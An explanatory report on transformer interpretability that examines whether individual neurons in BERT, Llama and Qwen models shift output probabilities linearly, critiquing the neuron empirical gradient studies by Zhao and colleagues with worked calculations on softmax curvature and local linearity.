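# Whether individual neurons in language models act linearly on output probabilities, and how linearity is measured

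## Neurons, output probabilities and what "linear" means here

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. GPT and Llama models predict the next token in a text, while BERT, an older Google model, fills in a blank. All of them are transformers, networks of stacked layers, each with two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of hidden units, which researchers call neurons. For a given prompt and position, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The base version of BERT has 36,864 neurons, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 352,256.

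Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, raised and lowered single activations while the rest of the model ran as usual, and reported that the probability of the correct answer mostly changed along a nearly straight line. This may be a general property of neurons, which engineers might use to control a model. It may also only reflect the fact that any differentiable function is approximately linear under small changes. Or the pattern may hold for the many neurons that hardly matter but not for the few that do. Judging between these interpretations requires knowing how the model gets from an activation to a probability.

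### From activation to probability

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the input token's vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far. A neuron's computation starts from this vector, usually after a normalisation step rescales it. This report calls the result x.

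BERT's neurons are ungated. Each has one input vector k, and its activation is

a = GELU(k · x), with GELU(z) = z Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is close to zero for strongly negative z, dips to about −0.17 in between, and approaches z itself for large positive z. Llama's neurons are gated. Each has a gate vector g and a second input vector u, and the activation is a product:

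a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design under the name SwiGLU and found that it predicted text better than ungated layers with the same number of parameters. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the result to "divine benevolence". The design has since become common. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

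Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one. They also note that flipping the signs of both u and the neuron's output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention, and an intervention that favours a token by raising the activation under one choice of signs would be lowering it under the other. Whether the effect is linear does not depend on this choice.

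From here on, gated and ungated neurons work the same way. Each neuron has an output vector v, and the feed-forward block adds a times v to the residual stream, along with the contributions of the layer's other neurons. Experimenters change a after GELU or the gate has acted, so the nonlinearity of the neuron's own activation function doesn't affect the result, and any curvature must come from later steps.

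| Step after the activation | Linear in the activation? |
|---|---|
| Multiply the output vector by the activation | Yes |
| Add the product to the residual stream | Yes |
| Later attention blocks | No: the attention weights depend on the stream |
| Later feed-forward blocks | No: GELU or SiLU, and in Llama also a product of two inputs |
| Normalisation | No: it divides the stream by a measure of its own size |
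| Final matrix, which gives the logits | Yes |
| Softmax, which gives the probabilities | No: it exponentiates the logits and divides by their total |

Equal increases in a token's logit, or raw score, do not produce equal increases in its probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their logits are equal, so each has a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 1 increases that token's probability to 73%. Raising it by another 1 increases the probability to 88%, and a third increase of 1 brings it to 95%.

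A few quantities account for the nonlinear steps inside the network. To trace which neurons matter for a given input, Arora and colleagues build a linear version of the model by freezing the divisor in the normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor that multiplies z in SiLU. The product in the gated neurons is still nonlinear, so they halve the gradient there (the derivative of the output with respect to an activation). In the unmodified model all of these quantities can change, and how much they change when one activation changes largely determines how close to linear the effect on the logits is.

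### Direct and indirect routes

A neuron's contribution reaches the logits in two ways. On the direct route, it stays in the residual stream until the final matrix turns the stream into logits. On the indirect route, it forms part of the input to later blocks and changes the outputs they add to the stream.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out the direct route in a simplified form that ignores normalisation. If e is the vector that the final matrix holds for a token, and x is now the residual stream without the neuron's contribution, then the token's probability is proportional to

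exp(e · x) × exp(a (e · v)).

The logit changes by a times (e · v), so it is exactly linear in a. The slope, e · v, is the same for every prompt because neither vector depends on the input. The slope of the probability does depend on the prompt, because softmax divides by a sum over all tokens.

Real models depart from this formula to different degrees. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), the original transformer normalises the stream itself between blocks, while many later models normalise inside the blocks. BERT keeps the original placement, so a neuron's contribution is divided again after every later block. The models in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) normalise only the input of each block, so the contribution stays unaltered in the stream until one last normalisation before the final matrix.

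In BERT, even the direct route is nonlinear before the softmax. According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 normalises the last vector and multiplies it by the embedding matrix, whereas BERT first passes the vector through an additional layer with a GELU.

The routes available to a neuron depend on its layer and on the position in the text where it activates. At the position where the model gives its answer, a neuron in the last feed-forward block has only the direct route. Most neurons in lower layers can act through both routes at that position, and their indirect route includes many nonlinear steps. An activation at any other position has only the indirect route, because only attention carries information between positions.

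### Interventions and the response curve

An intervention changes an activation during the forward pass and lets the rest of the model run on. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "[MASK] is the capital of Japan" and the token "Tokyo". Take a neuron whose activation on this prompt is a. Run the model with the activation at a − 2, then at a − 1.8, and so on up to a + 2, and write down the probability of "Tokyo" each time. Plotted against the shift δ, these values form the response curve:

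R(δ) = probability of "Tokyo" when the activation is a + δ.

The output shift is R(δ) − R(0). The curve is straight over a range of δ if the output shift equals a single constant times δ throughout. Each curve describes one neuron at one position, for one prompt and one token. Replacing "Tokyo" with "Kyoto" or rewording the prompt gives another curve, which may have a different slope.

Any claim that a neuron is linear has to specify the range of activations over which it holds. A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, so its curve cannot keep the same nonzero slope indefinitely. Shifting an activation can also give it a value that no text would produce. For example, subtracting 2 from a GELU activation near zero in BERT gives about −2, which no input text can produce. Linearity can also depend on which output is measured. The same runs can record the logit of "Tokyo" instead of its probability,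 and the two curves need not have the same shape.

Many experiments use other interventions, each of which gives a single point on the response curve. Setting the activation to zero shifts it by −a, and setting it to its mean over a dataset shifts it by the mean minus a. Arora and colleagues use the mean by default and caution that zero may put the network in a state outside its normal range. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) applied a clipped form of mean ablation to individual last-layer neurons of Pythia 410M, a small research model. This raised the entropy of the prediction, meaning its spread over tokens, clearly more for three neurons than for ten chosen at random. Entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so this result gives no response curve for any one token.

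One can also replace the activation with its value on another prompt. Arora and colleagues use paired prompts, such as "The parents", which takes the verb "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". They gradually move an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other and average the gradients along the way. They use the difference between the two verbs' logits as the output, which avoids softmax.

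A straight line fits any two points, so testing whether a neuron's effect is linear requires measuring it at three or more activation values. An experiment that compares the unmodified model with one ablation measures only two, so it can show that the neuron has an effect but not whether that effect is linear.

### Other uses of the word "linear"

Papers on language models also use "linear" in other senses, as in the linear representation hypothesis, which Gerstner and Schütze mention as background. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in the model's vector space. For example, "the next token is a verb" would be one direction, and a vector would contain that concept to the extent that it points that way. This is a claim about what vectors encode, not about the shape of a neuron's response curve. A neuron can have a straight response curve even if its output vector corresponds to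 no concept. On the simplified direct route, even a vector of random numbers would move every logit in a straight line. A neuron whose output vector is a clean "Tokyo" direction may still produce a strongly curved response if it pushes the probability of "Tokyo" close to 1.

Another sense of "linear" comes from linear classifiers, often called probes. A researcher records activations on many texts and fits a weighted sum of them to predict a label, such as whether a film review is favourable. If this works, the label can be recovered from the activations by simple addition. However, the researcher doesn't change any activations, and the classifier may rely on information that the model never uses for its answer. When Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear, they mean only that its output shifts closely follow a straight line, which differs from both of these senses.

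### Earlier work on what neurons contribute

The idea that a single neuron promotes or suppresses particular tokens predates the measurement of response curves. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's input vector is the key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value, which favours certain next tokens. They had graduate students inspect the texts that most strongly activated 160 neurons in a 16-layer model, and the students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron.

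To test the values, they took the direct route, multiplying each output vector by the final matrix, and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. They suggest that the lower layers may not work in the same vector space as the output. If so, the direct route is unreliable for low-layer neurons, and measuring their effect on the output requires running the full model.

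The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues examined the values, or output vectors, more closely. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that an output vector favours most and marked those that shared a concept, such as drinks or units of measurement. In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Increasing the weight of only ten output vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. This shows that neurons can be used to control the output, but the experiment measured the toxicity of whole passages, not how any one probability varied with any one activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the memory interpretation and starts from the same sum over neurons.

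Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, came closer to measuring a response curve. They gave BERT fill-in-the-blank prompts for facts such as the capital of Ireland. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its original value in 20 steps, computed the gradient of the correct answer's probability at each step, and combined the gradients into one score. Adding up slopes along a path gives the total rise, so the score equals the probability at the original activation minus the probability at zero, apart from the error of using 20 steps. The separate gradients contain information about the curve's shape, but the combined score does not, so a neuron with a straight curve gets the same score as one whose curve is flat until a sudden jump, if both curves start and end at the same probabilities.

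For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the roughly four neurons that scored highly across several wordings and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These similar changes are consistent with a linear response, but they are averages over many facts, with several neurons changed at once, so response curves that bend in opposite directions could cancel out. Zhao and colleagues cite this work among methods that, in their view, mostly rank neurons by importance and do not measure how the output depends on the activation.

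## The case that most neurons act linearly on output probabilities

Dai and colleagues' score for each neuron depends only on the two ends of a response curve. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, a December 2024 technical report, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga measured the points in between. They tested three BERT models and three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They then expanded the work into a longer preprint, and the version they presented at ACL 2025, a large computational linguistics conference, added newer Llama models and a Qwen model. The numbers changed between versions, although the design stayed much the same.

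### The experiment

The prompts come from MyriadLAMA, a dataset of factual questions that words each fact in many ways, so that results depend less on one phrasing. For each model, Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that the model answers correctly with a single token. They instructed the Llama 2 models, which were already trained to follow instructions, to answer with one token. Models split text into tokens differently, so the prompts may vary from model to model.

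For each response curve, the experimenters shifted one neuron's activation from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct token, which took 100 runs. Covering all 36,864 neurons of BERT-base for a single prompt would have taken about 3.7 million runs, so they measured samples of neurons. They chose neurons either at random or for having the largest positive or negative gradients, computed by backpropagation at the unmodified activation.

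These shifts are large compared with ordinary activations, at least in BERT. Over 1,000 prompts, activations in BERT-base ranged on average from −0.17 to 4.83, with a mean of −0.04. Most are therefore close to zero, and a shift of 2 moves a typical neuron far from its original activation. Llama2-7B has a wider range, from −21.6 to 7.13, with a mean of about 0.

### Correlation and the range of shifts

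Zhao and colleagues measured how straight the curves are using the Pearson correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. They took its absolute value, so that a falling line counts as much as a rising one, and averaged it over 10 prompts with 1,000 neurons each. They repeated this for ranges of ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10.

In the BERT models, randomly chosen neurons had high correlations even over a range of ±10, and higher ones over narrower ranges, as one would expect of curves that bend gradually. But in the Llama 2 models, random neurons had lower correlations over narrow ranges than over wide ones.

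Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise. They summed the absolute gradients of all neurons in each model and got about 130 for BERT-base but only 0.36 for Llama2-7B, which has many more neurons. The average Llama neuron therefore changes the probability by one or two millionths per unit of activation, and small computational errors can hide an effect of that size. Widening the range makes the true effect larger and adds points, so the correlation rises.

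According to the preprint, the gradients are 16-bit numbers with a precision of about 0.00000006. That is the smallest positive number the format can hold. The gaps between neighboring numbers are much wider for larger values, about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1. If the model's probabilities are also 16-bit numbers, a neuron that moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.60002 produces no visible change. A low correlation in such a case is due to rounding and is little evidence of how the neuron acts.

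This problem largely disappears for neurons with the largest gradients. In all six models, their correlations were highest over the narrowest ranges. At ±2, the average correlation was close to 0.99 in every model according to the technical report, while the preprint gives it as above 0.95. Zhao and colleagues used ±2 as their standard range from then on.

They also took their threshold for calling a neuron linear from these averages. The technical report counts a neuron as linear if r is at least 0.99 within ±2, and the later versions lower the threshold to 0.95. The preprint acknowledges that linearity has no strict definition here and defends 0.95 as a sign of a strong linear relationship.

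### How many neurons are linear

The main count uses 1,000 prompts and 100 neurons per prompt, which gives 100,000 response curves per model. Llama2-70B was limited to 200 prompts, or 20,000 curves, because of the compute required. In these counts, a "linear neuron" is one whose response curve is linear on a particular prompt, and the same neuron can fail the test on a different prompt.

In the ACL 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues chose the 100 neurons at random and report that more than 92% of curves pass in six of the seven models. The table compares these shares with those from the earlier versions.

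| Model | Technical report, r ≥ 0.99 | Preprint text, r ≥ 0.95, largest gradients | Appendix, r ≥ 0.95, largest gradients | ACL 2025, r ≥ 0.95, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.01% | 96.3% | 95.65% | 92.01% |
| BERT-large | 92.20% | 95.5% | 87.56% | 92.09% |
| BERT-wwm (a BERT-large variant) | 99.99% | 98.0% | 95.64% | – |
| Llama2-7B | 91.10% | 91.4% | 93.87% | 96.59% |
| Llama2-13B | 92.90% | 91.7% | 96.77% | – |
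| Llama2-70B | 91.81% | 97.7% | 92.08% | 92.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | – | – | – | 94.83% |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | – | 95.40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | 65.49% |

The obvious exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where about a third of the curves have a correlation below 0.95. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why. Gated neurons alone can't be the reason, because the Llama models also have them and at least 92% of their curves pass. Rounding noise could be responsible, as it seems to have been for random neurons in Llama 2, or Qwen's curves may really bend more. Only the second explanation would undermine the general claim, but the low correlations don't show which one is right.

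The other numbers are not fully consistent. On the same curves, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 cannot reduce the share of neurons that pass, but the reported share falls from 99.99% to 98.0% for BERT-wwm and from 92.90% to 91.7% for Llama2-13B. Either the sample of neurons or something in the computation must have changed.

It is also unclear which neurons the technical report counted. In its text, the default for all later analysis is the neurons with the largest gradients, but the caption of its table of shares describes a random choice. A high share would therefore describe either neurons in general, if the choice was random, or the neurons that matter most for the answer, if they were chosen by gradient.

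The later versions seem to settle this by providing both, and the two sets of shares are similar. But the figure for Llama2-70B is 92.08% in both sets. With 20,000 curves in each sample, such a match would be unlikely to happen by chance, so one figure may be a copy of the other.

In the earlier experiments, noise lowered the correlations of random Llama 2 neurons at ±2. But if 96.59% of the curves for random Llama2-7B neurons have an r of at least 0.95, the average r must be at least 0.918. Computing with more precise numbers could explain the improvement.

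The main finding still holds. The share stays between 87% and 100% in every BERT and Llama model, whichever sample and threshold one uses. Differences of a few points between models or versions shouldn't carry much weight.

### Layers and prompts

Linear neurons might still be confined to a few layers or a few kinds of prompt. Zhao and colleagues check this with a score that multiplies two quantities:

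generality = coverage × (1 − variance / largest possible variance)

For layers, coverage is the share of layers that contain at least one linear neuron, and variance is measured on the number of linear neurons per layer. The score for prompts works the same way. A score of 1 means linear neurons occur in equal numbers in every layer or prompt.

The score for prompts is 0.9999 in every model. For layers, it is 0.95 to 0.98 in the technical report. In the preprint's appendix, which uses the neurons with the largest gradients, the layer score is at least 0.99 for four models but 0.86 for Llama2-13B and 0.63 for Llama2-70B. These lower scores could occur even if no layer is nonlinear. If the neurons with the largest gradients cluster in certain layers, the linear ones among them will cluster there too.

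High scores are easy to obtain, however. A 32-layer model could have nearly all its linear neurons divided equally among 16 layers, with just one in each of the other 16. Coverage would be complete. If variance is largest when every linear neuron is in a single layer, the second factor would be 1 − 1/31, and the model would score about 0.97. The share of linear curves within each layer would be a more direct test.

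### The neuron empirical gradient

If a response curve is nearly straight, its slope summarises it. Zhao and colleagues call this slope the neuron empirical gradient, or NEG. They fit a straight line through the origin to the output shifts, by least squares. Writing δ for each activation shift and Δ for the output shift that it causes, the formula is

NEG = Σ(δ × Δ) / Σ(δ²),

where the sums run over all the shifts in the experiment. The line has to pass through the origin because a shift of zero changes nothing. An NEG of 0.02 means that raising the activation by 1 raises the probability by about 2 percentage points.

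In an invented example, shifting a neuron's activation by −2, −1, 1 and 2 changes the probability by −0.05, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. The numerator is 0.20 and the denominator is 10, so the NEG is 0.02. For a shift of 2 in either direction, the fitted line predicts a change of 0.04, but the probability actually rises by 0.03 or falls by 0.05. Because the shifts are symmetric around zero, this bend largely cancels out of the NEG. The slope is therefore a fair average over the whole range but doesn't accurately predict the change at either end.

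Like the response curve, the NEG is specific to one neuron, one prompt and one token, so measuring it across a whole model takes a lot of computation. For whole-model analyses, Zhao and colleagues therefore use NeurGrad, which estimates the NEG from the ordinary gradient without any interventions.

The estimates grow steadily towards the output in BERT, while in Llama 2 they peak in the middle layers, decline, and rise again in the last few. In layers with larger average effects, the effects also vary more from neuron to neuron, especially in BERT. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that influence is concentrated in fewer neurons.

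### Positive and negative neurons

A neuron is positive for a given answer if increasing its activation raises the answer's probability, and negative if it lowers it. The two kinds are almost equally common. In BERT-base, 50.19% of neurons are positive and 49.81% are negative, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and the other BERT models are even closer to an equal split. In Llama2-7B, the shares are 46.04% and 45.92%. The remaining 8% have an estimated slope of exactly zero, perhaps because their effects are too small for the number format to represent.

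Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to steer a model needs to know the sign of each neuron's slope. Much of the earlier work treated a high activation as a sign that a neuron contributes to an answer, and tried to strengthen knowledge by raising activations or erase it by setting them to zero. But setting a positive activation to zero makes the answer less likely only if the neuron's slope is positive, and makes it more likely if the slope is negative.

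The even split between positive and negative neurons is less informative. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, and reversing it turns a positive neuron into a negative one. Training starts from random signs, so about half the neurons in Llama should be positive regardless of their function. BERT lacks this symmetry, but about half of its output vectors would still promote any given token if they pointed in random directions.

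### Influence spread over many neurons

Zhao and colleagues tested how widely influence is distributed by ranking all neurons by the size of their NEG and adding up the sizes from the largest down. The total kept rising until they had included practically every neuron. They conclude that there are no "decisive" knowledge neurons that control an answer while the rest have no effect. The total rises more smoothly in Llama 2 than in BERT, so influence is spread more evenly in Llama 2.

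This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that an answer kept most of its probability when they set its knowledge neurons to zero. A few neurons can have large effects while many others have small ones.

It is harder to determine how unequal the distribution is. The preprint's appendix mentions that more than 1,000 neurons in BERT-base have NEGs with absolute values above 0.1. If that is the count for a typical prompt, these neurons, under 3% of the total, would contribute at least 100 to a sum that the technical report puts at about 130. A small minority of neurons would then have most of the influence, although the rest have nonzero NEGs. But the count comes from data on 1,000 prompts and may cover all of them combined.

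The same sum limits any plan to control a model by adding up small effects. In BERT-base, moving every activation by just 0.01 in its favourable direction would, by simple addition, raise the probability by 1.3, which is impossible. Llama2-7B is far from this limit, since moving every activation by a full unit would add 0.36.

### Shifting many neurons at once

Controlling a model would usually mean changing many activations together, and their effects may not add up even if the output responds linearly to each one. For example, if the output were the product of two activations, it would respond linearly to either one with the other held fixed. But raising both by 1 would change the output by the sum of the separate effects plus an extra 1. Products like this occur in Llama's gated neurons, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether effects add.

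Zhao and colleagues tested whether neurons' effects add in BERT-base and Llama2-7B. If they do, the joint output shift should equal the sum of each neuron's NEG multiplied by its activation shift. The researchers shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once (11% of the neurons in BERT-base and just over 1% in Llama2-7B) and compared the actual output shift with the accumulated NEGs estimated by NeurGrad. With activation shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation was at least 0.7 even for 4,096 neurons.

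The prediction gets worse with larger shifts and more neurons. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation for 4,096 neurons in Llama2-7B was still above 0.5, which the preprint calls moderate. In BERT-base, it stayed above 0.8 in every setting.

This is probably the most useful evidence for control in the study, because it tests a prediction about new interventions instead of describing the curves that produced the slopes. It is also clearly weaker than the single-neuron result. A correlation of 0.7 means that a straight line accounts for about half of the variation in the output shifts. Correlation also ignores scale, so the value in BERT-base could be high even if the predicted increases were several times too large.

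### What Zhao and colleagues conclude

The title of the ACL 2025 paper refers to "global linear controllability", and its abstract describes a "global linear relationship" between activations and outputs. "Global" seems to mean across the whole population of neurons. Zhao and colleagues contrast their approach with past research on a small subset of highly influential neurons, and argue that ignoring the rest has held back work such as knowledge editing, which tries to change particular facts in a trained model. They do not claim that the relationship stays linear for activation shifts of any size.

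Linear effects would make a model's output simpler to control. An engineer who knows a neuron's slope could calculate how far to shift its activation to get a desired change in probability. If the effects of different neurons also add up, the engineer could spread the change over many neurons without pushing any of them far from its normal range. The intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged, and removing it restores the original behaviour.

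The technical report and the preprint also propose the dynamic knowledge store hypothesis, in which a model's expression of a fact depends on the balance between many neurons, some raising the probability of the answer and others lowering it. Different sets of activations can therefore produce the same result. For example, if one neuron has an NEG of 0.02 and another has −0.02, raising both activations by 1 should leave the probability of the answer unchanged. The technical report contrasts this hypothesis with a static view, in which a few neurons hold a fact and a neuron with zero activation plays no part in it.

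The example follows from linear effects that add and have mixed signs. The hypothesis has less support as an account of how models store facts. The experiments measure how altering the activations changes an answer. They do not track how a model reaches the same answer through different activations without intervention, for instance when a user rewords the question. MyriadLAMA has several wordings for each fact, so it would suit such a test.

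### Classifiers built on the slopes

If NEGs reflect the knowledge stored in a model, they should also help identify correct answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this with MCEval8K, a collection of 22 multiple-choice tasks with up to 8,000 questions each. They used NeurGrad to estimate each neuron's slope for every possible answer to each question, then trained simple classifiers on the slopes.

Llama2-7B recognised paraphrases with 52.4% accuracy when given a few worked examples in the prompt, hardly better than guessing. A majority vote among 32 neurons, based on which answer had the largest or smallest slope, reached 82.1%. The vote also raised accuracy in detecting made-up statements in dialogues from 52.0% to 77.7%. On film reviews, where the model already scored 97.0%, the vote made no difference, and it added only 1.5 points on MyriadLAMA, the dataset used in the linearity experiments.

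A more complex classifier, a random forest of decision trees, scored 100% on several tasks. These included predicting the exact number of stars in an Amazon review, where the model's own accuracy was 48.4%, and choosing the year in which a fact was true, where the model's accuracy was 26.0%. Perfect scores on such tasks are hard to believe, and the trees may have relied on some clue to the right option that is unrelated to the skill being tested.

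Even the more plausible results provide little evidence about linearity, because a slope can be a useful input to a classifier whether or not the curve it comes from is straight.

### Limits of the experiments

Zhao and colleagues state that their findings on linearity cover only factual prompts with single-token answers. They plan to extend the work to other kinds of text and to multi-token answers, where each new token changes the input for the next. They also leave open whether adjusting activations can change a model's skills, as opposed to the probability of one answer.

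The experiments used only prompts that the model already answers correctly, and they recorded the probability of the correct answer. Editing a model to correct a mistake requires raising the probability of an initially unlikely token until it exceeds that of the wrong answer. The experiments did not measure the curves for such tokens, which may have different slopes and bend in different places.

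## The case that the linearity is only local smoothness

Every smooth curve looks straight over a small enough range. Language models compute their probabilities with differentiable functions, so this holds for every neuron's response curve, even if training gave the neuron no role. The measured curves may look straight only because the activation shifts were small compared with the distance over which the curves bend.

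Zhao and colleagues propose this explanation themselves and call it the Local Linearity Approximation Hypothesis. For a small shift δ, they approximate the output as its original value plus δ times its derivative. They base the hypothesis on three observations: correlations fall when the range of shifts widens, fall when many neurons shift together, and are higher in larger models, where each neuron matters less.

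The drop for many neurons is unsurprising in BERT-base, because their separate effects would soon add up to a probability above 1, so the curve has to flatten. The comparison between models is weaker evidence. In the ACL 2025 paper, a smaller share of curves passes the test for linearity in Llama2-70B than in Llama2-7B, although Llama2-70B has more than six times as many neurons.

### How much the softmax bends a curve

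A Taylor expansion splits a response curve into parts of increasing order:

R(δ) = R(0) + R′(0) δ + ½ R″(0) δ² + …

R′(0) is the gradient and R″(0) is the curvature, both at the unmodified activation. The curve is close to straight while the δ² and higher-order terms are small compared with the δ term. If the gradient isn't zero, Taylor's theorem guarantees this for small enough shifts, but how small depends on the model.

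The softmax is one place where the curve can bend, and its contribution is easy to calculate. Let g_v be the derivative of token v's logit with respect to the activation a. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total:

ln p_j = logit_j − ln Σ_v exp(logit_v)

Differentiating both sides and multiplying by p_j gives

dp_j/da = p_j (g_j − Σ_v p_v g_v).

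The sum is the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. A neuron therefore makes "Tokyo" more likely only if it raises the logit of "Tokyo" by more than this average. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability.

This formula accounts for a pattern that Zhao and colleagues found on PAWS, a paraphrase task with the answers "yes" and "no". For 97.21% of neurons, the estimated slopes for the two answers had opposite signs, and the correlation between the slopes was −0.9996. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of strong polarity, but probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. If "yes" and "no" hold nearly all the probability, any change in a neuron's activation that raises one must lower the other by nearly the same amount.

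To find the curvature, it helps to compare "Tokyo" with all other tokens combined. Write p for its probability and take the logit margin over the rest, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose this margin changes by a constant k for each unit of activation. Then

p′ = k p (1 − p)

p″ = k² p (1 − p)(1 − 2p)

and the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term is

(½ p″ δ²) / (p′ δ) = (1 − 2p) k δ / 2.

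For a token with probability 0.3 and a shift of 2, the ratio is 0.4 times k. The table compares the straight-line prediction with the exact result for three values of k.

| k | Straight-line change for a shift of 2 | Actual rise at +2 | Actual fall at −2 | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 40% |

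At k = 0.01, the bend is too small to see in a plot. At k = 1, the probability rises by 0.46 in one direction and falls by only 0.25 in the other. Neither change differs from the linear prediction by exactly 40%, because third- and higher-order terms also matter at this size.

The bend also depends on p. At p = 0.5 the second-order term vanishes, and the curve is an S, straightest in the middle. The curve bends upwards below 0.5 and downwards above it. The direction of the bend is the same for positive and negative neurons because p″ depends on k².

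The factor p(1 − p) also complicates comparisons between prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that slopes were on average 5.36 times larger when the prompt contained worked examples, and suggested that the examples activate neurons that carry the relevant skill. But a change in p alone could have a similar effect. If the examples raise the probability of an answer token from 5% to 50%, p(1 − p) grows by a factor of 5.3 even if k stays the same.

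All this assumes that k is constant, but in a real model it isn't quite constant. The nonlinear steps before the softmax can add to the curvature or partly cancel it, and so can changes in how the competing tokens share the remaining probability.

### Why one neuron usually has a small effect

BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, and Llama2-70B has about 2.3 million (80 layers of 28,672). In each model, all neurons and attention blocks add to the residual stream, and normalisation rescales the total, so one neuron's effect depends on how large its contribution is relative to everything else in the stream.

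The gradients are better evidence that k is small than the number of neurons alone, since large effects could cancel out across many neurons. Dividing the summed gradients that Zhao and colleagues give in the technical report by the number of neurons gives an average of 0.0035 for BERT-base and less than half a millionth for Llama2-70B. If the answer has a probability of 0.3, the average k in BERT-base is about 0.017, and the second-order correction for a shift of 2 is 0.7%. For Llama2-70B, the correction is below 0.0001%.

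With numbers like these, the typical response curve has to be straight unless the later layers bend it far more than the softmax does, so its straightness doesn't require any special property of neurons.

There are two exceptions. First, some neurons have much larger gradients than average. At p = 0.3, a gradient of 0.1 means that k is about 0.48, and the correction is 19%. Second, k can be large even when the gradient is small if the model is almost certain of its answer. At p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so even a gradient of 0.0035 means that k is about 0.36. Over a shift of 2, the second-order term would then offset about a third of the straight-line change.

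### Whether a shift of 2 is small

One can object that a range of ±2 is too wide to call local. In BERT-base, a shift of 2 is about 50 times the size of the mean activation. Taylor's theorem would also hold for a model whose curves were straight only within ±0.001, so it doesn't explain why they stay straight across ±2.

A differentiable function isn't necessarily close to linear over such a range. The neuron's own activation function, GELU, is smooth, but raising its input from −1 to 0 increases its output by 0.16, while raising it from 0 to 1 increases its output by 0.84. Knowing only that language models are differentiable is therefore not enough to predict how most response curves would look over ±2.

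The experiments did find that one neuron's effect is usually small, even for shifts that are large for that neuron. This is useful for control, because an engineer needs to know how far to trust a linear estimate. It is less informative about neurons in particular. If small effects fully explain the linearity, adding a random vector of the same length to the residual stream should produce equally straight curves. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would be a simple test of whether neurons are special.

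A shift of 2 in activation is also not comparable across models. Dividing a gated neuron's input vector u by 10 and multiplying its output vector v by 10 changes nothing the model does. But the activation is then a tenth as large, so a shift of 2 has the effect that a shift of 20 had before. A neuron could therefore pass the linearity test in one version of the model and fail it in the other. Scale might explain some of the difference between Qwen and the Llama models, though no one seems to have checked.

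### Comparing the fitted slope with the gradient

The local explanation is easy to test by comparing the NEG, or fitted slope, with the gradient, which is the slope of the response curve at a shift of zero. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so if the curves are straight, the two must be equal in both size and sign.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two for 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the correlations the ACL 2025 paper reports between the measured NEG and three estimates of it. Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, and NeurGrad is Zhao and colleagues' own method.

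| Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 0.996 |
| BERT-wwm | −0.89 | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama2-13B | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.997 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.03 | – | 1.000 |

The gradient predicts the size of a neuron's NEG well but often gets the sign wrong. The average correlation between their sizes is 0.961. When signs are included, neurons with positive gradients tend to have negative NEGs in the BERT models, and the two are only weakly related in Llama 2.

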